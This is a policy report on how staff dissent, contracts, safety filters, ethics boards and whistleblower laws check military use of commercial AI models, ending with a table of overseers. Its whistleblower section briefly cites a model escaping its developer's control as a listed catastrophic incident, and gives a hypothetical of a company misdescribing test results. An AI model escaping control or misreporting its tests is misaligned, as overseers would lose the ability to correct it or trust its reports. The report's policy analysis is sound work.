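Google's internal review can still stop a military project. Turner mentions that the company withdrew from bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Reviewers can judge a drone contract because they know roughly what the customer wants. When a contract allows any lawful purpose, they have no particular use to examine, and once the model runs on a classified network, nobody is likely to tell them how the military uses it.

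### A union vote and resignations

In early May DeepMind's staff in Britain voted to unionise over the military contracts, Fortune reported. Unlike a signed letter, a union can put a demand to management without exposing the person who first raised it. Google also came under pressure from investors in June, when the world's largest sovereign wealth fund backed a push for more oversight of how governments use the company's AI and cloud services.

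Turner left that month and published his essay in July. By then, he knew of only one other person who had resigned over the contract, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android. Mayrhofer said management had "lost its moral compass". Dean left on 5 August. Turner added a note praising him for honouring his pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connected Dean's departure to the Pentagon. Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that several senior researchers left at about the same time. Current and former staff complained of delayed models and a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts", so the contracts were at most one cause of the departures.

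Two researchers who had criticised the contract in April resigned in October. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, had written on X the day after the signing that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work at DeepMind. When he left, he told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little ability to see them.

Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently through power grids. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, writes that she began to doubt the company after learning of its cloud contract with Israel. She stopped work the day after news of the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday, and her last day was 20 October. In a farewell letter she urged her colleagues to "stay human". The BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total.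 Google has not announced any change to the contract.

### Whether AI staff speak more freely

In some respects, staff at AI developers have been freer to dissent than earlier weapons scientists were. Kirsch publicly condemned his employer's contract in April and kept his job until he chose to leave in October. The letter to Pichai reached the newspapers the day it was sent, while the Army kept Leo Szilard's petition secret. Turner's managers mostly ignored him, and he writes that he declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. By contrast, Roy Woodruff's director at Livermore demoted him, and Woodruff had almost nowhere else to practise his speciality.

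Some AI staff fear that dissent will harm their careers. Liguori told the BBC that "people are scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk", and she spoke despite contractual restrictions, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. The Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* reported that other current and former employees described the same fear. Google replied that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation, in a statement printed in NDTV's *'Ashamed To Work'*. These accounts could both be accurate, since a policy can prevent dismissals while employees may still doubt that a critic will be promoted.

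Staff who object to military work also have limited options at other developers. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI hold classified contracts too, and Anthropic would still sell to the military on its own terms. An engineer who wants to avoid military AI entirely may have to stop working on the most advanced models, much as a weapons physicist with doubts might have to leave weapons physics. Turner was unemployed when he published his essay.

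AI staff can discuss these contracts openly partly because they know so little about what the military does under them. Woodruff had seen the results of secret tests and could have gone to prison for publishing them. Google's engineers can argue about leaked contract terms, but they cannot see the missions. According to Turner, even Amodei does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of an Iranian girls' school. Staff have therefore protested against what the military might do, and laws that protect reports of actual wrongdoing would not cover most of these protests. The few engineers with clearances who install and maintain the systems may learn more, but they are bound by the same secrecy as staff at a weapons laboratory.

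Speaking freely has given staff little influence over contracts since 2018. The DeepMind letter of 2024 and the Google letter of 2026 both failed, and OpenAI changed some terms of its deal but kept it. The Maven protest had more support, with about 4,000 signatures in 2018 compared with little more than 600 in April 2026. By 2026 the Pentagon also had more suppliers to choose from and had just penalized Anthropic for refusing its demands. Staff were therefore asking Google to risk similar treatment, rather than just to give up one project as they had in 2018.

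### Who should decide

Staff who support defence work seldom write open letters, because their company is already doing what they want. Their views are therefore hard to find in the public record, and the number of signatures on a protest is a poor guide to what other staff think. The anonymous OpenAI employee told CNN that many colleagues saw a need to support the government while the United States competes with China. Some also resented the praise for Anthropic, which had worked with the Pentagon and Palantir for years with little scrutiny. Hassabis has similarly argued that Google needs to work with democratic governments so that their values prevail.

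Supporters of the Pentagon's position also argue that an elected government should decide how a country defends itself. Voters can remove a president, but they have no say over Amodei or the signers of a Google petition. Amodei accepts much of this argument. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he has maintained that the military must make operational decisions, and that Anthropic wanted to exclude only two broad kinds of use.

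The argument is strong against an engineer who wants to choose the military's targets, but weaker against a company that declines to sell. Hegseth himself said he had many other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal did not stop the government from doing anything lawful. It would have been different if every capable company had refused together. Turner hoped Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might form such a coalition, which would have given a few private firms something close to the veto Hegseth objected to.

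The argument also does not mean that any particular person must do the work. Liguori is an Italian living in London who could not vote for or against the government that would use her research. She can reasonably refuse to contribute to American defence policy, though her lack of a vote is a reason not to give her a say in it.

Anthropic's two limits also rest on different kinds of authority. Claude's developers know more than most officials about the technical question of whether it is reliable enough to control a weapon, as David Parnas did about missile-defence software. That objection will lapse if the models become reliable enough. Whether the government should use AI to monitor its own citizens is a political question, and Anthropic's engineers have no special standing to answer it. But if Amodei is right that the law has fallen behind the technology, "lawful" includes uses that no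 legislature has considered, and the Pentagon cannot claim that voters' representatives approved them. Congress could settle the matter with a law, and Turner argues that even a company that felt forced to sign could have lobbied for one.

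## How oversight of state-funded AI developers compares

Protests by AI staff have rarely changed a military contract, so it matters who else can check what the government does with their employers' models. Inspectors general, whistleblower laws and review panels apply to AI developers as well as weapons laboratories, but they work differently for a company that earns nearly all its money from other customers and often cannot see how the government uses its product.

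### Contract money and blacklisting

Fortune's *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm* describes the agreement Anthropic lost as a $200 million contract, but that figure was a ceiling over two years, so the Pentagon might have paid much less. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, roughly $17 billion of it in the third quarter, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. At its third-quarter rate, it took in $200 million in a little over a day.

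The payment therefore gave the Pentagon little leverage over Anthropic. The Pentagon gained more by designating the company a supply-chain risk, because the label affects other customers. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes estimates that Krishna Rao, the company's chief financial officer, gave a federal court in March. Rao estimated that the company might lose hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 from defence work alone, and "multiple billions" across the whole business.

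Most of that larger loss would come from companies that sell to the government and also use Claude. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a company whose contract includes the relevant clauses may have to find out where it uses Anthropic's products in government work, report that use, and stop it if the department tells it to. Whether the ban also covers office tasks, such as drafting invoices, depends on the case. Cautious company lawyers may decide it is simpler to use another supplier's model for everything.

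Anthropic tried to reassure these customers. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth implied that no military contractor could do business with the company, Anthropic answered that he had no authority to impose such a broad ban. Amodei (2026) added in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the law required the department to use the least restrictive means of protecting its supply chain. Amodei may have been right about the law, but Rao's estimate already accounted for customers who would read the ban as broadly as possible.

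The company had a reason to make the damage look large, since it was asking a court to stop the blacklisting. Its revenue for the nine months was still about 1,200 percent higher than a year earlier, so the blacklisting at most slowed its growth. A smaller supplier might not survive the same treatment, and executives of larger suppliers know that a refusal could cost them far more than the contract.

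The appeals court's reasoning in September could apply to other developers. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after installation, but the judges found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every company that trains its own models fits that description. The firm asks whether a logistics contractor that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection is now also a supply-chain risk.

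The two courts also disagree about whether the government was punishing criticism. The California judge called the first designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The appeals court found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the second designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations. In November the government told the full appeals court that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, Foretek reported. That is hard to accept, because other suppliers need to know whether they can publicly criticise a contract's terms while negotiating it.

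### Equity and non-disclosure agreements

An AI company can also make dissent expensive for its staff without government involvement, because much of their pay is equity (shares or rights to shares). In 2024 OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, even with facts already public, or lose equity they had already earned. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. After the press found out, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

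That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking, and that whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared did not involve illegal conduct. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so another company could still write similar agreements.

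A court might refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but few employees would want to take that risk. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. Financial regulators dealt with this problem by making it an offence to impose an agreement that would stop someone from reporting to them, even if it never silences anyone.

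Losing equity is less severe than losing a security clearance, because Kokotajlo could still work in AI and talk about it. An AI engineer who works on classified systems could lose both.

Sayidali and colleagues argue that equity gives AI companies unusual leverage over staff because employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges it. Anthropic has had less of this leverage since it listed on Nasdaq in November, as Adevărul reported, because its employees no longer need the company to find buyers. Staff still lose unvested equity if they leave or are dismissed.

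Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has punished a critic. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Koch and colleagues list the case as part of a pattern, though Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right.

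### What the contracts let a developer control

A developer can limit what a customer does with its model through the contract or the software. Google's contract with the Pentagon allows any lawful use, but adds that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI quoted in The Decoder, reads this as meaning only that such use would be unwelcome, not that it would breach the contract.

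Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law institute at New York University, notes that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to approve each attack after the system has picked a target. The contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

The software limits are mainly safety filters, which check requests and answers and block those on forbidden subjects. OpenAI wrote on its blog that it kept full control of its "safety stack", the filters and other protections around its models. Google agreed to help the government adjust its filters on request, according to an unnamed person who described the contract to The Information. This comparison could change if the full contracts became public.

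Control of the filters would be a stronger safeguard than the wording about intention, because a filter can block a request even if nobody at the company sees it. But somebody has to decide in advance what to block, and a filter has little information about why a soldier is asking. A request to compare two lists of vehicles might come from a mechanic or from someone choosing targets.

Once a model is running on a classified network, its developer can learn how it is used in a few ways. The customer may complain that the model refuses certain tasks, as happened with Claude. The appeals court counted those refusals against Anthropic even though the company had since dealt with them. A customer's request for a looser filter also reveals something about what it wants to do. The developer's few cleared engineers see some of the use but may not pass on what they see. Otherwise, the developer has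 to rely on newspapers, which is how the public learned that the military had used Claude in choosing targets in Iran.

The appeals court's decision may make filters harder to keep. If the ability to influence a model is enough to make its developer a security risk, the Pentagon has grounds to blacklist any company that controls the filters. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms in February and has not used this argument against the company, but OpenAI would have to consider it in any disagreement over what to block.

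### Company committees and channels for concerns

Large AI developers have set up their own bodies to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors and chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can delay a release until the company addresses the committee's concerns. Developers also publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the protections they will add if they find them.

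Some of these frameworks give staff a way to complain. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let employees anonymously report possible violations to the official in charge of the policy. Complaints about that official could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public, a practice that had embarrassed OpenAI a few months earlier.

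Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to give staff who work on serious safety risks an anonymous channel to report concerns. The company must update the person who reported every month and brief its directors and officers every quarter. These rules are better than what Peter Buxtun had at the Public Health Service, where the head of his section could stop answering him.

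These channels are narrow, however, because safety frameworks are mostly about what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, and much less about what a lawful customer does with it. A DeepMind engineer who objects to a Pentagon contract may complain to her manager or to an ethics reviewer, but she is not reporting a breach of the framework, and the framework has no rule for either of them to apply.

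A company's directors could choose to consider a dissenter's objection, so it matters who elects them. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual arrangement in which a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors. The seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters, and employees can vote on a few limited questions through a special class of shares.

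In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concludes that Anthropic's founders can overrule the company's trust if the employees side with them. Staff at a national laboratory have far less influence over who runs it. But thezvi also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The trust does not review contracts, and it was Anthropic's executives who decided to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

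### The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons

If a developer cannot see how the military uses its model, the military's own reviewers become more important. Their main rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The 2023 version does not ban such weapons, but it requires realistic testing, a legal review, and a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

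Most new autonomous weapons also have to pass a senior review twice, before development starts and again before they reach the troops. Three officials conduct each review, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent. Some systems are exempt, including those that defend a base or ship against sudden attack while a person supervises. Congress has also required an annual report on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Defense Department approves and deploys.

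The review gives senior officials a real chance to stop a weapon, but all the reviewers work for the sponsor, and engineers at the developer have no formal role in the review.

The definition also leaves out most of what the Pentagon does with language models. If Claude ranks possible targets and an officer chooses one, the system is not an autonomous weapon under the directive, because the officer selected the target. This is true even if the officer had only twenty seconds to decide and no practical way to check the ranking. The directive's senior reviews do not cover that case, although the laws of war do.

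As a separate check, the president appoints, with the Senate's consent, a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees tests of major weapons under realistic conditions and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. A major programme cannot go into full production until the director has reported.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the testing office to 46 people, about half its previous size, arguing that it duplicated work elsewhere in the department. The armed services run many of their own tests, but they also want their programmes to succeed. The cut came as the Pentagon was adopting AI quickly. Commercial models change much more often than missiles do, so testing one version may provide little information about the next.

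In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a programme to catch some problems with AI systems already in use. It would collect reports of systems that cause unintended harm or operate outside their approved limits, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). Service members, civilian staff and contractors' employees could make protected reports, and the programme would include a procedure for classified ones. No federal programme currently collects such reports comprehensively.

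The draft gives weak protection to people who report in good faith. It bars "adverse contract action" against them on the basis of "that report alone", so an official with a second reason could still act. The defense secretary would choose the person who runs the programme. Wiley, which advises contractors, warns that companies might hesitate to share unfinished models with the government if they had to report every weakness.

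### British and European ethics review

Britain's Ministry of Defence has an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which it set up while writing the principles it published in 2022. Its members come from universities, industry, civil society and the ministry, and a senior ministry official has chaired it. The panel advises on policy but does not approve projects and has no veto.

The panel is weak by the tests that apply to any advisory board. The ministry appoints it, sets its questions and decides what to publish, and nobody has to respond to its advice. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on autonomous weapons asked the ministry to publish the panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes, and to let the panel examine how the principles worked in practice. A panel that helps write principles can still do some good, because officials and engineers can later quote them. Google's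 2018 principles were useful to its staff in this way until the company changed them.

The European Defence Fund, through which the European Union pays for military research, has a stronger procedure. Companies that apply must assess the ethics of their own proposal. The European Commission then screens the proposal with help from independent experts and sends serious cases to a fuller assessment. The Commission can attach conditions to the grant or reject the proposal. The fund is barred from paying for lethal autonomous weapons that would strike people without meaningful human control over the choice of targets, apart from some defensive systems.

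Unlike American ethics boards, the European experts are allowed to consider what a weapon is for. But they depend heavily on what the applicant tells them, and the Commission that chooses them also wants the fund to succeed. Their authority covers only the grant. A company that fails the screening can look for money elsewhere, and a national government that buys the finished system can use it without asking them.

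### Whistleblower law for AI staff

Many of the dangers that AI staff worry about don't involve breaking the law, at least for now. Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company whose tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its engineers think anyone could get around, releases the model and misdescribes the test results. A prosecutor might decide after a disaster that this was a crime, but an employee who reported it to the government beforehand could not be sure of any protection.

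California's SB 53 was an early attempt to fill this gap. It protects certain employees who report a danger from a "catastrophic risk" to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only listed kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a chemical weapon or escaping its developer's control.

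Sayidali and colleagues object that this threshold is too high. A cyberattack that did $50 million of damage would fall far below it on cost alone. An employee also has to estimate the size of a disaster that hasn't happened, which is a lot to ask of someone deciding whether to risk their job. But the law separately protects reports that a developer has broken its other duties, including a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This protection would help the employee in Bullock and Arnold's example if the false statements were about catastrophic risk.

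The law has a bigger gap for military work, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The exclusion is reasonable, since a state cannot easily regulate the Pentagon. But as a result, the law's main protection does not cover an engineer who fears what the military will lawfully do with a model.

The EU's AI Act relies on the Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law that protects people who report breaches of EU rules. The European AI Office opened a secure channel for reporting breaches anonymously in November 2025, and legal protection for people who report them was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The directive lets people go to an outside authority without first complaining to their employer. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the channel is of little use for reporting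 problems with them.

#### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the United States Congress, would cover more. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect current and former employees of AI companies, as well as independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

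Under the bill, an employee could report that the company had failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. She would not have to name a law the company had broken. Civil servants have worked under a similar test for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. It does have to be specific, and Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not protect someone reporting a highly speculative fear about future AI.

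Employees could take such concerns to the government or to someone inside the company, but not to the press or a campaign group. They could not waive their rights by contract. Bullock and Arnold defend the limits on disclosure as a way to protect trade secrets, and argue that the bill would place little burden on companies because they would only have to refrain from retaliating. Buxtun's experience counts against relying on official channels alone, since nothing changed at Tuskegee until a reporter had his documents.

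Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but want three changes. The bill would void a silencing agreement only after someone had spoken, so they would also penalise companies for imposing one. They want it to cover unpaid outside testers, whom a company can cut off for finding something inconvenient. They also want it to state that taking back equity is retaliation, so that nobody has to spend years in court to settle the question.

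Suppose an engineer with a clearance discovers that a model on a military network has begun misclassifying ambulances as army trucks, and that her company is ignoring the problem. SB 53 probably would not protect her, because of its exclusion for lawful federal activity, and the EU's AI Act does not cover military systems. Her best protection is section 4701, the American law for defence contractors' staff, which covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But a court might not count foreign civilians as the "public". It is also unclear whether the section covers agreements like Anthropic's of July 2025, which procurement law treats separately from ordinary contracts and grants.

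The new bill could help her on both points. It would cover her as an employee of an AI company, whatever form the agreement took, and she could describe the danger as one to national security. But it would not let her tell anyone without a clearance what she had seen.

Congress had not passed the bill by the start of December 2026. Grassley tried to get it through the Senate in late September by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500 reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

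The whistleblower proposal's best chance was probably the annual defence bill, because Congress nearly always passes one. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the fiscal year 2027 bill. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on the final text in late November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), published on 1 December, reported that lawmakers were pressing to add limits on selling AI chips to China. It was therefore still undecided whether the final bill would include the whistleblower amendment.

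Employees can also go to Congress now, but Executive Order 14438 may make it harder for a committee to follow up on what they report. Days before the order, the White House counsel gave agencies a similar rule, telling them to get his office's approval before agreeing to appear before Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). A committee looking into the ambulances could have trouble questioning both the company and the officials who bought the model.

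### American national laboratories

The Energy Department's laboratories build their own AI and also use commercial models. In 2025, Los Alamos installed OpenAI models on a supercomputer that serves scientists at the weapons laboratories. Because its own staff run the computers, a weapons laboratory can see how its scientists use a model on secret work, which the companies can't.

Laboratory staff also have some formal rights that most AI company staff lack. Under the department's Part 708 rule, contractors' employees may report a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety. They may also refuse work that they reasonably fear would seriously injure someone, if they have first asked the employer to remove the danger. An administrative judge in the department hears retaliation cases and can order the laboratory to give someone their job back. Separately, staff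 can file a "differing professional opinion" on a technical question about safety, health or the environment for a panel to consider.

These rules come from an industry that handles plutonium and explosives, and they are better suited to reporting accidents and hazards than to objecting to a weapon. A physicist at Los Alamos could probably use them to report that an AI system was giving wrong instructions for handling radioactive material, but they would not help him if he thought the laboratory should not use AI to design warheads. The judge and the panel also belong to the sponsor or the laboratory, which was a problem for Woodruff and other former Livermore employees.

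### Chinese state-backed institutes

The Chinese state pays for several large AI institutes, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and the science ministry helped found in 2018. National rules on ethics review for science and technology have applied to such institutes since December 2023. Ten bodies issued the rules, including the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

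An institute that does ethically sensitive research in fields such as AI must set up an ethics committee of at least seven people, including experts in ethics or law and someone from outside the institute. Researchers need the committee's approval before they begin, and the committee can follow the work afterwards and take complaints. Some projects need a second review by outside experts whom the authorities approve. These projects include work on highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people's safety or health, and on algorithms able to mobilise public opinion.

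On paper, these rules cover more AI research than the American ones do. A committee can consider a project's effect on public order even if the research has no human subjects, whereas an American board would have no authority over such a project. But concern for public order can also serve the state that pays for the research. For example, a committee could more easily reject a model on those grounds if it helped citizens organise a protest than if it helped the police find the protesters.

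A Chinese research institute appoints its own review committee, as an American university does, but a Chinese researcher whose objection is rejected cannot safely take it to anyone independent of the state. Soviet scientists at Biopreparat, the state's biological weapons program, were in a similar position. Unlike them, however, many Chinese AI researchers do civilian work that is published, and they can usually find private employers.

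### Where evidence on dissent is missing

There is far more evidence about Google than about any other developer, because its staff sign open letters and leak contracts. There is no comparable public record of dissent over AI for the American national laboratories or the Chinese institutes. Complaints about secret work seldom become public, so the lack of a record does not show that their staff are content.

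Chinese researchers have even stronger reasons to keep a complaint private. Outsiders rarely see the ethics committees' decisions, so it is hard to tell whether the committees ever turn down a project that the state wants. The rules are poor evidence of how the committees behave, just as the Pentagon's 1953 consent rules were poor evidence of how its researchers behaved.

No public survey covers the engineers who maintain models on classified networks for American companies, although they are the private employees most likely to see misuse. Companies do not generally publish how many concerns their staff raise or what happens to those concerns. SB 53 will provide a little of this information by requiring California's attorney general to publish, from 2027, an anonymised yearly summary of the reports that employees make to that office.

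### The overseers compared

The Pentagon's inspector general and the congressional committees can investigate AI as they can any other military programme. They and the Pentagon's own reviewers are the only overseers in the table that can examine how the American military uses a commercial model on a classified network. Of these, only the committees are independent of the president.

| Overseer | Who appoints it | What it can see | What it can stop | Whom it may tell |
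|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's directors | The company's models and safety tests | A model's release | The board, and the public if the company agrees |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | What the company shows it | Nothing directly, but it can replace most directors | The directors |
| Senior reviewers under Directive 3000.09 | The president, mostly with the Senate's consent | Secret designs and test results | An autonomous weapon, unless the deputy secretary waives the review | The defense secretary, and Congress through a yearly report |
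| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | The president, with the Senate's consent | Secret test plans and results | Full production of a major weapon, until the director reports | The defense secretary and Congress |
| Pentagon inspector general | The president, with the Senate's consent | Secret records, with some exceptions | Nothing | The defense secretary, Congress and, if the report is not secret, the public |
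| Congressional committee | The House or Senate | Secret records, if it can get them from the government or the company | A programme's funding, if Congress agrees | The public, except for secrets |
| UK AI Ethics Advisory Panel | The Ministry of Defence | What the ministry shows it | Nothing | The ministry |
| European Defence Fund ethics experts | The European Commission | The proposal and the applicant's own assessment | Nothing directly, but the Commission can refuse the grant | The Commission |
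| Energy Department field office | The Energy Department | The laboratory's daily work, including secret work | Work at the laboratory | The department |
| Chinese institute's ethics committee | The institute | Projects that researchers submit | A project | The institute and the authorities above it |
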